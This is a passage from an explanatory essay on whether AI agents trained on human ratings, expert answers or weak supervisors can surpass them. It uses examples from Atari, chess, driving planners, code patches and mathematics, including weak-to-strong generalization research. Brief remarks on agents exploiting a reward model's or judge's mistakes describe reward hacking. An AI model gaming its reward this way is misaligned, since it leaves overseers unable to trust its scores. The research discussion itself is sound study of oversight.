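### Trainers who lost to their own agents

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, did compare agents with their trainers. They replaced TAMER's simple formula with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images, and they tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Programs that learned from the game's score had done badly at Bowling. Even after days of training, several scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270.

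Nine people each played two full games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. Every agent at least matched its trainer's average score, and six of the nine beat it. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. It also passed the best earlier program for the game, which had learned from human demonstrations.

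This is direct evidence that people can train an agent to do better than they do. However, the trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before giving a mark, usually two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so they were judging results they had just seen. A trainer who sees nine pins fall doesn't have to understand why the spin worked, so she gives a good mark even to a throw she would never have tried. In Silver and Sutton's terms, much of this feedback was grounded rather than based on prejudgement. The experiment therefore suggests that rating can take an agent past the rater's own skill when results appear quickly, but it doesn't show that rating would work for a move like the odd Go stone, whose result appears much later.

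The trainers were also beginners who had played only two recorded games. Some of their agents' advantage may have come from consistency, since a program can repeat its highest-rated throw exactly, while a person often mistimes theirs.

### Mistakes that cancel

Combining several raters can remove some of their mistakes. Suppose three raters each pick the better of two moves 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

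$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

With 11 such raters, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. An agent that follows the majority can therefore be much more reliable than anyone who trained it.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that raters share. If all the raters misjudge the same fifth of positions in the same way, the majority will be wrong on all of them, so it can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many people vote. When most raters are wrong, a majority vote is right even less often than a single rater. For example, if only one amateur in ten sees that G is better than K, a majority of three will see it 2.8% of the time.

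In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found this kind of cancelling in models trained to imitate chess players. They trained three models to continue the written record of a Lichess game, one on games by players rated up to 1,000, one on players up to 1,300 and one on players up to 1,500. The models' input included neither the board nor the players' ratings.

The first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data, but only when the researchers set a low "temperature", which makes a model choose its most probable move more often. Commonly, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability $p$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives four moves probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 95%. The model then almost always plays the players' most common choice,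 as if they had voted on the move.

The low temperature is essential. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that its expected score then can't be higher than the best player's, because an average can't be higher than the highest value in it.

Lowering the temperature to nearly zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, which fits the idea that the model was avoiding individual players' blunders.

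The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that people's moves in common positions were less varied in the data with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1,500 and 2,000 players. The mistakes that remain at 1,500 are more often ones that everyone makes.

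A low temperature also suppresses rare good moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and gave wrong answers for the rest. A language model trained on what the experts wrote answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts got each question wrong, but their wrong answers were all different, so the correct answer was the most common.

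This only works if there are many ways to be wrong. A rater who can only approve or disapprove of an action has just one way to be wrong, so if 80 out of 100 raters were mistaken, they would all give the same mark and outvote the other 20.

Abreu and colleagues also point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. A model can still do better than each of its sources, but only if the people who are better on a question are also more likely to answer it, as when lawyers answer most of the questions about law. A developer could apply this to ratings by sending each action to people who know that kind of task.

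Abreu and colleagues describe another possibility, combining knowledge that no single person has. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where the founder was born, a model might work out the founder's birthplace from the company's name. An agent could in principle surpass all its raters this way, by putting together a plan whose parts different people would each recognise as good. The raters would have to mark the parts separately, since none of them could judge the whole plan.

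Much of the day-to-day variation in a rater's numerical marks cancels in a similar way when an agent learns to predict her average mark. Picking the action with the best average can then beat her own choices. The capped shortfall score prevents this, as it did for B in the Go example. Averaging is also risky when raters have different plans in mind, since a mixture of two good plans can be worse than either.

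### A weak engine that ranks world champions

Averaging over many moves can also help a judge rank players who are better than the judge. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used the chess program CRAFTY to compare 14 world champions, although CRAFTY was weaker than at least some of them. For each move in their championship matches, they calculated

$$\text{loss}=E(\text{CRAFTY's best move})-E(\text{move played}),$$

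where $E$ is CRAFTY's evaluation of the position after the move, measured in pawns. Each champion's score was his average loss. This is the capped shortfall score with CRAFTY's favourite move as the plan, so a champion who found something better than CRAFTY did could only lose by it.

Guid and Bratko ranked the world chess champions by using the chess program CRAFTY to evaluate more than 37,000 positions. They argued that CRAFTY's occasional errors would cancel out on average. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first, but he tended to play simple positions, which offer fewer chances to go wrong. When Guid and Bratko estimated how everyone would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

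In *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006), the computer scientist Søren Riis objected that CRAFTY itself would come top of any such list, and that a stronger program might do badly because it would play less like CRAFTY. He thought the method measured which champions played most in CRAFTY's style. One of his examples is a bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short in 2001, which he calls crushing and says may have been the only way to win. CRAFTY marked it down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

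Guid and Bratko replied, in a letter published with Riis's review, that a judge need not be as good as the players it ranks. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the engine finds it with probability $c$, and there are $n$ inferior moves that each is equally likely to choose by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$p'=pc+\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{n}.$$

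With ten inferior moves and an engine that is right 70% of the time, players who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time score 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All the scores are too low, but the order is correct. The player who is only as accurate as the engine gets no advantage from matching it.

The formula preserves the order whenever $c$ is greater than $1/(n+1)$. With ten inferior moves, an engine that found the best move just 10% of the time would still rank the players correctly, given enough positions.

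The argument depends on independence, which Riis's example calls into question. Suppose one position in ten is deep, and in each of these CRAFTY chooses the same natural but inferior move. Player A finds the best move in every deep position and in 88% of the others. Player B plays the natural move in every deep position and finds the best move in 92% of the others. A is right 89% of the time and B 83%. But if CRAFTY judges the ordinary positions perfectly, its choices will match A's on 79% of moves and B's on 93%. It will therefore rank B above A, and testing more positions would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

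*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, a later study of such methods, agrees with Riis that average loss measures how far a player differs from the engine, not how many errors he makes. In 2008 Guid, Perez and Bratko examined how far one can trust an analysis by a program rated below many of the players it analyzed. If a ranking stays the same when a stronger engine judges the games, that is good evidence about the players' averages, but CRAFTY's mark for Kasparov's bishop move would still be wrong.

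A single bad mark hardly affects an average. A penalty of two pawns adds 0.002 to a player's average loss over 1,000 moves, while the gap between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov in their 2006 match was about 0.011. But a program that learns from CRAFTY's marks has to choose a move in each position. In Kasparov's position, it would learn that at least 20 moves were better than the winning one, and accurate marks for the rest of the game would not change that.

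A developer might therefore be able to use a weak judge to choose between two finished agents but not to train a better one. Even the choice is reliable only if the agents haven't trained on the judge's scores. An agent would get the highest possible score on Guid and Bratko's scale by always playing CRAFTY's top-ranked move, so training on the scale would push every agent towards CRAFTY's level.

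Adding up changes in evaluation would presumably cancel the two-pawn loss once CRAFTY rated Kasparov's position as winning, just as it canceled the amateur's low mark for G. Guid and Bratko's score never cancels the loss, because it compares each move only with the best option in the new position.

### Students that overrule their teachers

A strong AI model may already know enough to recognise some of its rater's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

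$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the small teacher gets 60% right, the large student gets 70%, and the same large model would get 80% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The researchers used 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and reward modelling with people's preferences between chatbot replies.

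| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Letting the student keep its confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

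Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. The researchers think this is because the student, a large model, has already learned most of what it needs from vast amounts of text, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. For example, a student that can already tell whether a film review is positive needs only rough labels to identify that as the task.

For the language questions, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for sticking to its own confident answers. In simplified form, the student minimises

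$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{teacher's label},p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\text{student's own answer},p),$$

where $p$ is the student's predicted probability and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty for differing from a target. This has the same effect as training on a weighted average of the two answers. Suppose the student's own answer is yes, the teacher puts only 40% on yes, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The combined target is then $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$, so the student goes on saying yes. If the teacher had been certain of no, the target would have been 0.5. A student with this setting can overrule a hesitant teacher but not a certain one, and a larger $\alpha$ gives it more independence.

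With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the extra term raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students and didn't help on some sets of questions. It also doesn't distinguish confident correct answers from confident mistakes, so it works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher.

On the chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap, so Burns and colleagues tried a different remedy. They had the weak model teach a slightly stronger one, which then taught the next, and so on up to the largest. This improved the results on chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

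Reward modelling, the task most like rating an agent, had the worst results. Training the student on the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people preferred, recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to 30–40%, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the true answers. They did not train an agent on the resulting reward models, so the study doesn't show whether the models would stay reliable once an agent started looking for their mistakes.

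### Why the student doesn't simply copy

Burns and colleagues note that, in theory, a student trained on unlimited data to fit its teacher's labels would reproduce them perfectly, mistakes included, and so do no better than the teacher. In practice, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. A small model's mistakes seem hard for a large one to learn from limited data, perhaps because they follow no pattern that the large model uses.

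The student does start copying the teacher if training goes on long enough. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell, even before it had seen every example once. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of two small image-recognition networks. With plenty of data, the student in their model corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse.

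*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations into three kinds. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper also analyses a student with none of these advantages, including the effect of the number of new examples the teacher labels for it.

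*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives how large the improvement can be in simplified networks, where a wider network is a stronger one. In the best case, the student's error shrinks with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all.

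Mistakes that follow an easy pattern are more dangerous. If a teacher has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them, the student can pick up the same shortcut, because grass is as easy to see as a cow. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies such misleading associations and finds that the student does considerably better after a second round of training on only the examples it is confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the student learns when to trust its teacher. It notes that students trained on weak labels still do worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confident wrong labels can ruin the student's learning when new examples differ from the old ones.

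Human raters' mistakes may be easy for a model to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that their large models had not been trained to predict small models' answers, while future models will have been trained on a great deal of text showing what people think. Such a model could learn to predict a rater's mark for an action, errors included, as easily as it learns whether the action is good. Their large models may also have had an easier task than a superhuman agent would, since text written by people already contained many of the right answers. In a small test without this advantage, newer vision models that had never seen a label learned from an old image classifier and still did significantly better than it did.

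More data of the same kind may not close the remaining gap. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its mathematical framework, a student trained on weak labels doesn't approach the correct answer no matter how many labels it gets. The teacher's labels and the student's earlier knowledge are both biased, and mixing two biased estimates doesn't usually give an unbiased one.

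In the Go position, suppose the program has learned elsewhere to estimate its chance of winning after G at 80%, while the amateur estimates it at 50%. If the program weights the two estimates equally, it gets 65% and plays B, which both of them put at 70%. If it gives its own estimate three-quarters of the weight, it gets 72.5% and plays G. But with that same weighting, it would also play a move that wins only 30% of games if it overrated that move at 90%, because a rater's correct estimate of 30% would lower the combined estimate only to 75%.

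## Scoring by closeness to an expert's answer in driving, code and mathematics

Developers can spare a rater from looking at every action by collecting an expert's answer once and having a program measure how close the agent comes to it. The expert's answer might be the path a person drove, a programmer's fix for a bug or a worked solution in mathematics. This measure is often more lenient than requiring an exact match because a near miss earns partial marks, but the top mark still goes to whatever the expert did.

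### Driving close to a human's path

A driving planner takes in the road and the traffic and outputs the path a car should follow over the next few seconds. A simple way to mark it is by the average distance from the path a human drove:

$$\text{average distance error}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert x_t-x_t^{\text{human}}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the planned position at the $t$-th of $T$ moments. Suppose a box lies in the road and the human driver passes two metres to its left. A planner that passes two metres to the right of the box is four metres from the human's path at that point, while one that drives straight into the box is only two metres away and so scores better.

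Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared closeness to a human driver with success in simulated driving. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which gives planners two scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score replays a recording and measures how far the planner's predictions for the next eight seconds are from the human's positions and headings. For the closed-loop score, the planner steers the simulated car. This score rewards safe distances, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and progress along the human's route, and an at-fault collision usually reduces it to zero. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car.

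| Planner | Closeness to the human path | Driving, recorded traffic | Driving, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (fixed rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (fixed rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

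PDM-Open came closest to the human path of all the planners, although it receives only the middle line of its route and how the car has been moving, with no information about other vehicles. IDM, a rule published in 2000 for following the car in front at a safe distance, was far from the human path but drove better than every purely learned planner. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its original value, its closeness score rose from 38 to 48 but its driving score in traffic that reacted to it fell from 77 to 54, so tuning that setting for closeness would have made the car drive worse.

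PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths, at five speeds and three positions in the lane, and follows the best. PDM-Hybrid takes that path and uses a neural network to make everything after the first two seconds more like a human driver's path. The simulator steers only by the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as before, but its closeness score doubles from 42 to 84. When the network adjusts the whole path, the closeness score rises slightly more, to 87, but the driving score in traffic that reacts to the car falls to 58.

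Part of the gap between closeness scores and driving scores comes from good plans that differ from the human's. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, so it lost points only for closeness. PDM-Open chose the human's lane there, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. It failed because it didn't copy the human well enough, so a ceiling at the human's level doesn't explain the failure.

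The driving scores have weaknesses too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the reacting vehicles follow a rule similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. However, IDM did about as well in recorded traffic. PDM-Closed also chooses its paths using a score very similar to nuPlan's own, so its lead may partly reflect a good fit to the test.

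### Three rated paths instead of one

A planner would lose fewer points for choosing another good path if the score allowed for several. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a score for a dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter.

A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the five seconds after the critical moment in a recording. A program picks a varied handful of these, and raters choose three to score. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters may deduct more if several problems occur together. At least one of the three must score 6 or more, the threshold for counting as safe and feasible. The raters can see what other road users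 did next, so their scores can draw on hindsight.

The rater feedback score then compares a planner's path with the three rated ones. It looks at where the car would be after three seconds and after five. A position close enough to a rated path gets that path's score $s$, and one further away gets less:

$$s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},\qquad d=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

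The $\Delta$ terms are distances from the rated path, along the road and to the side, and the $\tau$ terms are the tolerances. At 11 metres per second or faster, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. They shrink to half that at very low speeds. At each time, the planner gets its best score against any of the three paths. The final score is the average of these two scores, but never less than 4.

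Suppose raters gave 10 to a path that swerves around the scooter, and the planner swerves wider, by 1.5 metres after three seconds and 2.5 metres after five. If no other rated path is near, the planner scores $10\times0.1^{0.5}=3.2$ for the first position and $10\times0.1^{0.39}=4.1$ for the second. The average is 3.6, but the minimum score is 4, so the planner gets 4.

Any path far from all three rated ones gets the same score of 4, however good or bad it is. That is lower than the score for a copy of a mediocre path that raters gave a 6. Raters never saw the new path, so the 4 doesn't reflect their judgement of it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the planner that got a 4 had made a real mistake, turning right where all the rated paths turned left. A good but unusual path is most likely to be marked down if the model that generates the candidate paths would never produce anything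 like it.

Some developers have trained planners on these measures. Poutine, which used the rater feedback score as its reward, scored 7.99 on it. AutoVLA, which used average distance error as its reward, scored 7.56, while HMVLM scored 7.74 without any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues credit Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its choice of reward. But the three systems also learned from different data, and the comparison uses the score Poutine was trained on. Nobody tested them by having them drive, even in simulation, because generating realistic camera images would have taken too much computing, so we don't know which would crash least.

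### Patches that resemble the programmer's

For software, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a language model to fix bugs by rewarding it for resembling the human fix. They collected public code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model received a description of the bug and the relevant files, and it had to write a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. A patch in the wrong format got −1. Otherwise the reward came from a standard Python function that measures how similar two texts are:

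$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of characters in the stretches that match, and $T$ is the total number of characters in the two patches.

Suppose a function averages a list called `xs` but crashes if the list is empty. The programmer adds a line that returns 0 in that case. The table compares this line with two others that a model might write.

| Patch | Added line | Similarity | Passes tests |
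|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's | `if len(xs) == 0: return 0` | 1.00 | Yes |
| Correct but different | `if not xs: return 0` | 0.73 | Yes |
| Wrong by one character | `if len(xs) == 1: return 0` | 0.96 | No |

The wrong patch still crashes on an empty list and now also returns 0 as the average of a list containing only the number 5.

Wei and colleagues' training method compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same bug:

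$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If the model tried just the two patches that differ from the programmer's, the wrong one would get +1 and the correct one −1. Training would then make the correct patch less likely, even though its reward is 0.73. A reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them would make it more likely. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring different patches that work equally well.

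The reward still improved the model considerably. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs, and a patch has to pass tests to count as a fix. Wei and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. When they gave the model the files that needed changing, the original version fixed 5.4% of the bugs in one attempt and the trained version fixed 34.8%. Much of this gain came from learning the format, which the original model got right only 12% of the time. But not all of it did, because a version trained on example solutions got the format right as often as the rewarded model and fixed 29.6%. When the rewarded model made 500 attempts at each bug and used tests to help choose among them, it fixed 41.0%.

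Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the human patch and 0 for anything else. Real patches vary so much that the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model learned less than it did with partial credit.

They did not train the same model on passing tests, which would have shown how much the similarity reward limited its performance. Running tests takes a lot of computing power, and many projects don't come with a setup in which their code will run. DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did train on tests, but mostly for programming contests. It fixed 49.2% of the same bugs, but it was almost ten times as large, so this is weak evidence about the reward. It also scored higher than 96% of human contestants on the contest site Codeforces, so training on tests did not limit it to the level of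 an ordinary programmer. All these figures are from early 2025, and newer coding agents do far better.

### Marking the steps of a solution

In mathematics, a developer can reward each step of the reasoning or only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tried both methods on school problems with a language model of 70 billion parameters (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). They counted wrong answers and had people check the reasoning behind the correct ones for faults.

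| Training | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models chose by majority vote among 96 attempts. The third also used a reward model to choose, so its lead does not come from the step rewards alone. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the checkers often disagreed. For the model rewarded only for answers, the figure could be from 8% to 32%.

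The step rewards came from people who saw a reference solution next to the model's and looked for the model's first step that contained a false statement or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. They did not penalize a correct step for being absent from the reference. As with the capped shortfall score, such a step earned no extra credit, but that matters less in mathematics, where a step usually can't be better than correct.

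Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did this on a larger scale at OpenAI, with competition problems and 800,000 human labels. They trained one reward model to predict whether each step was correct and another to predict whether the final answer was. Each model then picked the solution it rated highest from many attempts. The step-based model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question, the step-based model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the answer-based model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

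The step-based model scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimates that each step is correct. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 0.82. If one of those steps is valid but unusual, and the model gives it only 30%, the score falls to 0.25. Later steps can't make up for that low estimate, whereas in the Go position a later gain could cancel the amateur's low mark for G. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solution-writing model on these scores, so we don't know how much such training would discourage unusual steps.

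Later methods get the labels without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by how often the model's own continuations from it reach the correct answer. This estimates the step's value for the model that will continue from it, so an unusual step scores high if the model can follow it up, as the Go program could follow up G.

### Learning from the final answer

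Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature*, that human examples of reasoning cap a model's performance and stop it from finding better, less human ways to think. To test this, they trained a model called R1-Zero without such examples. They started with a language model trained on a vast amount of text and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and logic, for code that passed tests, and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.

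On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with numerical answers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it took the most common of 16 answers to each question, it reached 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score. Its solutions grew longer, and it checked and reconsidered its work more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

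The finished model, R1, began with the same language model but first learned from thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. Guo and colleagues report results along the way:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after human-like examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
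| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

Comparing R1-Zero with the second column alone would be unfair, since that version of R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning. After its first round it was still behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, as the argument predicts, but it was ahead in programming. The two models' training differed in other ways, too. For instance, R1 got a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. (R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.)

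I think this is modest evidence that human examples can steer a model away from good ways of reasoning. The examples did not set a fixed limit on performance, because rewards for correct answers raised R1's AIME score by 15 points after it had learned from them. R1-Zero also drew on human reasoning, since its starting model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code written by people, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves.

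Rewarding a model for its final answer also means comparing that answer with a reference. But the comparison covers only the result, so the model can get full marks by any method. This works when the right answer has just one form, as in AIME, where it is always a whole number, but it wouldn't work for an essay.

### Proofs without a reference solution

A mathematical proof usually has no final number to compare, but a computer can check the argument itself. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code. The computer then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and established results. Lean doesn't compare the proof with a reference proof, so an unusual argument passes if it is valid.

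In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major open problems, along with Lean versions. One is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain systems of equations, it is extremely hard in general to satisfy even 1% of the equations, even if 99% could be true at once. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz warns that OpenAI's write-up is not especially readable for human mathematicians, in the abstract for a talk about the proof that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted in *Podcast about the Topic*. Raters who scored the write-up by how well they could follow it might have marked it down.

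Experts can also rely on the checker when they judge a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a quantum information problem that he had left open in 2016. He presumes the proof is correct and mentions that there is supposedly a Lean version.

Somebody still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people meant. If a mistake in the translation makes the theorem easier to prove, Lean will accept a proof of the easier version. Lean also can't be used to determine whether a result is worth proving.

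### When the expert's answer is wrong

Most fields have nothing like Lean, so developers depend on reference answers that may contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts. Most would take a world expert about a day or less, and each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a computer and web search, solved 49 of them.

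Astra at first seemed to have got several more wrong. When Chandra and colleagues examined these cases with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

If a developer had rewarded an agent for matching the original answers, the agent would have lost marks for correct answers wherever the originals were wrong. The same would happen with an AI judge that marks by its own answers. When the experts are nearly always right, their errors limit the agent only once it is about as accurate as they are.

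We can calculate how often the agent is right when it disagrees with the expert's reference answer. Suppose the reference answers are right 92% of the time, the agent is right 98% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never the same. The agent is right and the reference wrong on $0.98\times0.08=7.8\%$ of problems, and they disagree on 9.8%, so the agent is right in about 80% of disagreements. If the agent is right on only half of all problems, that share falls to 7%.

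Checking the disagreements would miss any mistake that Astra and an expert both made, because Chandra and colleagues would have counted that answer as correct. Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to an equation, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues say that the problem's writer knew things that the agent didn't, and that the solution involves some play on the wording.

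### Why developers use closeness anyway

So the expert's answer is a good guide for a weak agent, and it is also easy to score against. Wei and colleagues had about 11 million code changes to draw on after filtering, and needed only to compare the text of two patches. Xu and colleagues could score planners on dangerous situations without building a simulator or putting a car on the road.

Partial marks also help when the agent almost never succeeds. Wei and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each bug during training. If each attempt has a 5% chance of fixing the bug, all 16 will fail with probability $0.95^{16}\approx 44\%$. When that happens, a reward for passing tests would be 0 for every attempt, and the model would learn nothing from that bug. Similarity to the human patch would still rank the attempts, and while the model is this weak, the closer ones are probably better on the whole.

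As the agent improves, it fails all 16 attempts less often, and more of its patches are correct but different from the expert's. Partial marks therefore help less and do more harm. A developer who is able to run the tests could give full marks to any patch that passes and half its similarity score to any that fails. In the example of the empty list, the correct alternative would get 1 and the wrong patch 0.48. The agent would still get some guidance when all its attempts fail, and it would no longer lose marks for a correct fix that differs from the expert's.

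## What disagreement among experts does to the score

When a developer collects answers from several experts, the answers often differ. The agent still needs a single score, and some obvious ways of combining the answers train it to do something every expert would reject.

### Combining plans and combining marks

Suppose a car is approaching a box in the road. Half the expert drivers would pass one metre to the left of it, at position −1, and half would pass one metre to the right, at +1. If the developer penalises the car's position $x$ by its average squared distance from the experts' positions, the penalty is

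$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2=x^2+1.$$

Passing on either side costs 2. The lowest penalty is 1, and the car gets it by staying at 0 and hitting the box.

Using plain distance is not much better, because the average distance to the experts' paths is 1 everywhere between −1 and +1, so hitting the box scores the same as avoiding it. Measuring the distance to the *nearest* expert's path does work here, and Waymo's score with three rated paths is similar.

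The developer could also ask the drivers to score each path. A driver who prefers the left might give it 10, the right 9 and the box 0, and one who prefers the right might swap the first two scores. The averages are then 9.5 for each side and 0 for the box. So averaging experts' scores for each action can be safe even when averaging their plans causes a crash.

The match score avoids the crash differently, by never mixing plans. Suppose ten experts each give credit only for their own plan, and four choose A, three B, two C and one D. An agent that always chooses A scores 40%, the highest possible score. D may be the best of the four plans, but it scores 10%, and an even better action that no expert planned scores zero.

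If the same ten experts looked at the better action and gave it a signed value score, it could rank first. That depends on whether they agree about an action's merits once they have seen it.

### How often experts agree

NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice measured how often reviewers disagree by sending some of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

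The 23% disagreement rate includes many borderline papers, and it falls to 16% if a borderline acceptance and a rejection count as agreement. But most papers are rejected, which makes agreement look high. In 2021, each committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed least about the best work. One recommended 29 of the papers for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received. Reviewers' scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

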